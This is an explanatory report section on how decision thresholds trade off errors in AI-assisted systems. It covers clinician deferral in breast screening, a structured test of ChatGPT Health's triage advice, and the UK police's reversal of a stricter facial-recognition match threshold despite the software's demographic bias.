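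A reviewer who misses 80% of a system's errors is a weak safeguard. The formula gives a higher tolerance in this case because the reviews are less worth paying for, but that doesn't make patients any safer. It is better to hide the system's answer until the doctor has recorded an independent one. This takes longer, so doctors can review fewer cases.

When a threshold produces too many alerts, staff may learn that most are false and dismiss a true one. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts in hospital prescribing software. Many of those overrides were probably right, because many alerts did not matter for the patient. In the 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model, the threshold used produced about seven false alarms for every true one.

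Lowering an alert threshold can reduce the number of patients who get help if staff then act on a smaller share of alerts. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis. A low threshold produces 600 alerts and flags 60 of these patients, but staff act on only 40% of alerts, so 24 get help. A higher threshold produces 250 alerts and flags 45 patients, and staff act on 70% of alerts, so about 32 get help. These figures are invented. A hospital would have to measure its own response rates, which it can do without diagnoses by recording whether staff act on each alert.

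CoDoC, a system that Google researchers published in 2023, uses past cases to find the AI confidence scores at which doctors did better than the AI. It then sends new cases with those scores to a doctor. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, a doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. On UK breast-screening records, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

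The doctors' opinions in those records did not depend on CoDoC's choices, so the results cannot show how doctors would behave once they knew they were receiving only cases the AI had found hard. The error limit in StratCP, a later method, excludes mistakes that doctors make on the patients it passes to them.

### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

A consumer chatbot escalates by advising the user to see a doctor, and nobody checks the advice. Within weeks of launching ChatGPT Health in January 2026, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

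In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the service that month with 60 written cases made from 30 scenarios. One version of each scenario gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. For each case, they varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The 16 combinations produced 960 responses in total.

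The service had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once. Three doctors had judged the right level of care for each case. Half of the cases had one right answer.

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
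| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The paper's abstract mentions failures at the "clinical extremes" and then gives 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. These figures are the shares of correct answers, so the error rates were about 65% and 52%. Some summaries, including Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), present them as error rates.

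The 52% comes from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of four classic emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the main artery), it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, 33 of 192 responses (17%) were not urgent enough. Both percentages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how many real emergencies the service misses.

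The errors in the table harm different people. A patient with worsening asthma who waits a day could die. A patient with a sore throat who sees a doctor unnecessarily loses time and perhaps money, and other patients wait longer for an appointment. The 65% figure for "too urgent" advice to people who could stay at home includes advice to see a doctor within weeks, so it does not mean that the service sent all those people to hospital.

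Adding measurements reduced over-triage of the home-care cases from 95.3% to 34.4%. But all five under-triaged responses about diabetic ketoacidosis came from the version with measurements. Several explanations described stable vital signs as reassuring, although the blood results met the criteria for the condition.

The service also has a banner that directs users in crisis to a suicide helpline. For one patient who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave only symptoms and in none when it included laboratory results and vital signs. A fixed rule that showed the banner whenever a user mentioned a method would not have depended on those measurements, if the program recognised the mention.

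Playing down the symptoms had a narrower effect than some summaries suggest. It raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% in the 480 responses to borderline cases, where two neighbouring triage levels were acceptable. The often-quoted odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the scenario, and does not mean that shifts became 11.7 times as common. Only three of the 480 responses fell below both acceptable levels. In the urgent and emergency cases with a single right answer, the under-triage rate was 13.4% when someone played down the symptoms and 17.9% when no one did, a difference that could be due to chance.

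### Why wrong triage does not reveal the threshold

The test shows that ChatGPT Health gave the wrong advice, but several faults could have caused it. Suppose the right rule is to send anyone with more than a 9% chance of an emergency to hospital. If the service puts the asthma patient's chance at 5%, its estimate is too low. If it puts the chance at 20% but sends people to hospital only above 30%, its threshold is too high. Either fault would produce the advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Recalibration would fix the first fault, and lowering the threshold would fix the second. The service may also choose its advice without comparing any probability with a threshold.

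The written explanations do not settle this. In one response about diabetic ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health listed the condition as the most likely diagnosis but still advised waiting. In the asthma case, its explanation repeatedly mentioned that the patient could speak in full sentences. It may have treated the lack of visible distress as a reason to wait, but a language model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. The prompt also asked for a confidence percentage, but that does not give the probability of an emergency. If confidence in "24 to 48 hours" is 80%, the remaining 20% could belong to a more urgent level or a less urgent one.

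The service already recommended the emergency department in 35 of the 160 "24 to 48 hours" responses, and failed to recommend it for 33 of the 64 emergencies. Lowering the threshold for emergency care would catch more of those emergencies, but would probably also send more of the "24 to 48 hours" cases to the emergency department. Better ranking could reduce both errors, and Yamin and colleagues' later analysis suggests that the ranking could have been improved.

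The test prompt required ChatGPT Health to answer with one letter, even if it would normally ask questions first. A real user could have answered those questions, so the service might do better in an ordinary conversation than it did in the test.

Conversation with users can also make triage worse. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discusses the study alongside a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, which gave members of the public medical scenarios to discuss with a chatbot. The language models alone chose the right level of care in 56% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 45%, no better than people without them. Those models were older than ChatGPT Health, but the trial shows that a user may leave out facts or misunderstand the advice. Ranji argues that the decisive test is performance in real triage.

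Results for such a service can also go out of date quickly. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their prompts over three days in January, when the service appeared to use GPT-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI has since surpassed.

### The match threshold in UK police searches

Police in the UK can compare a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software scores each comparison for similarity and returns the best matches above a threshold. Police make about 25,000 such searches a month in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The system commits to an answer when it names a possible suspect, and with a stricter threshold more searches return nobody.

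*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reports on internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK police forces. Police chiefs had learned in September 2024 that the facial recognition software was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead each month.

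Official documents confirm the bias but do not mention the change of threshold, so the account of the reversal rests on the documents that the reporters saw. The Home Office's summary describes the software's test results and the human checks that follow a match. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that officials learned of the bias in March 2024 and ministers in October 2024. The data protection regulator, the ICO, found out only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

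The error rates come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an official test of the software. The laboratory searched for pictures of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 images. The table's true match rate is the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database. The false match rates are the shares of searches that returned someone when the right person was not in it.

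| Threshold | True match rate | False match rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the Home Office's summary gives a true match rate of over 99% at the police's setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because only those thresholds reached that rate in this test. At those thresholds, the false match rate for Black people was at least 5.5%.

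Different measures of bias can favour different thresholds. At 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for white women. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was only about five times as high as for white women, but the gap was 57 percentage points, up from about 10. Someone who looked only at the ratio could conclude that 0.70 was fairer. At 0.90, there were no false matches for any group, but the system found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

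### Leads, correct matches and the people in the database

The forces complained about the number of leads, which anyone can count without knowing who committed the crime, but that count includes wrong leads as well as right ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about eight percentage points of true matches and removed every false one, so many of the leads the police lost may have been wrong.

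The test can't show how many true matches the higher threshold would lose in real investigations, because its pictures were mostly clear and well focused. Blurred images from security cameras tend to get lower scores even when the match is correct, so the threshold would lose more true matches in real investigations than in the test. To find out how many, the police could have taken a random sample of the searches that the higher threshold left without a match and checked how many of the suggested people later investigation had confirmed or ruled out.

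The test figures allow a rough comparison of thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 finds the right person in about five more of every 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, and returns wrong people in about 104 more of every 1,000 searches for people who are not. If the two kinds of search are equally common, that adds about 20 searches with a false match for each additional correct match. The figure is about six for white people and 60 for Black people, although the additional correct matches used to calculate these two figures come from only a handful of searches. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 adds fewer than two searches with a false match for each additional correct match.

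A false match affects someone whose custody photograph is in the database, not the person in the picture police submitted, and that someone may then be suspected of a crime they had nothing to do with. The laboratory estimated who would be the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if the people in the submitted pictures had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested. Asian men made up about 7% of the arrests but 27% of the top false matches. Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the top false matches, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the top false matches. The test database had equal numbers from each group, so the shares of false matches in the real database would differ.

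The Home Office defends the lower threshold on the grounds that no decision rests on the software alone. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the match again, and police must look for other evidence before acting. If those checks caught every mistake, the lower threshold would only waste police time. The case for it therefore depends on how many false matches the operators and officers miss.

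Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence" (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, citing a Guardian report). Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors did not give a rate at which officers miss false matches, so there is no figure to put into the formula for a fallible reviewer.

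The police chiefs' documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. This is limited reassurance, because police do not always record their use of the software, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison tools. Someone the police question and release may never learn that a false match was the reason, and without a record, the case can't be included in later error counts.

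The Home Office has bought a new algorithm and reports that it can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The government also plans a law on police use of facial recognition. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether each use works well enough to be acceptable. Whoever decides will need to know the threshold, because the same algorithm returned a wrong person in none of the laboratory's searches at 0.90 and in a third of them at 0.70.
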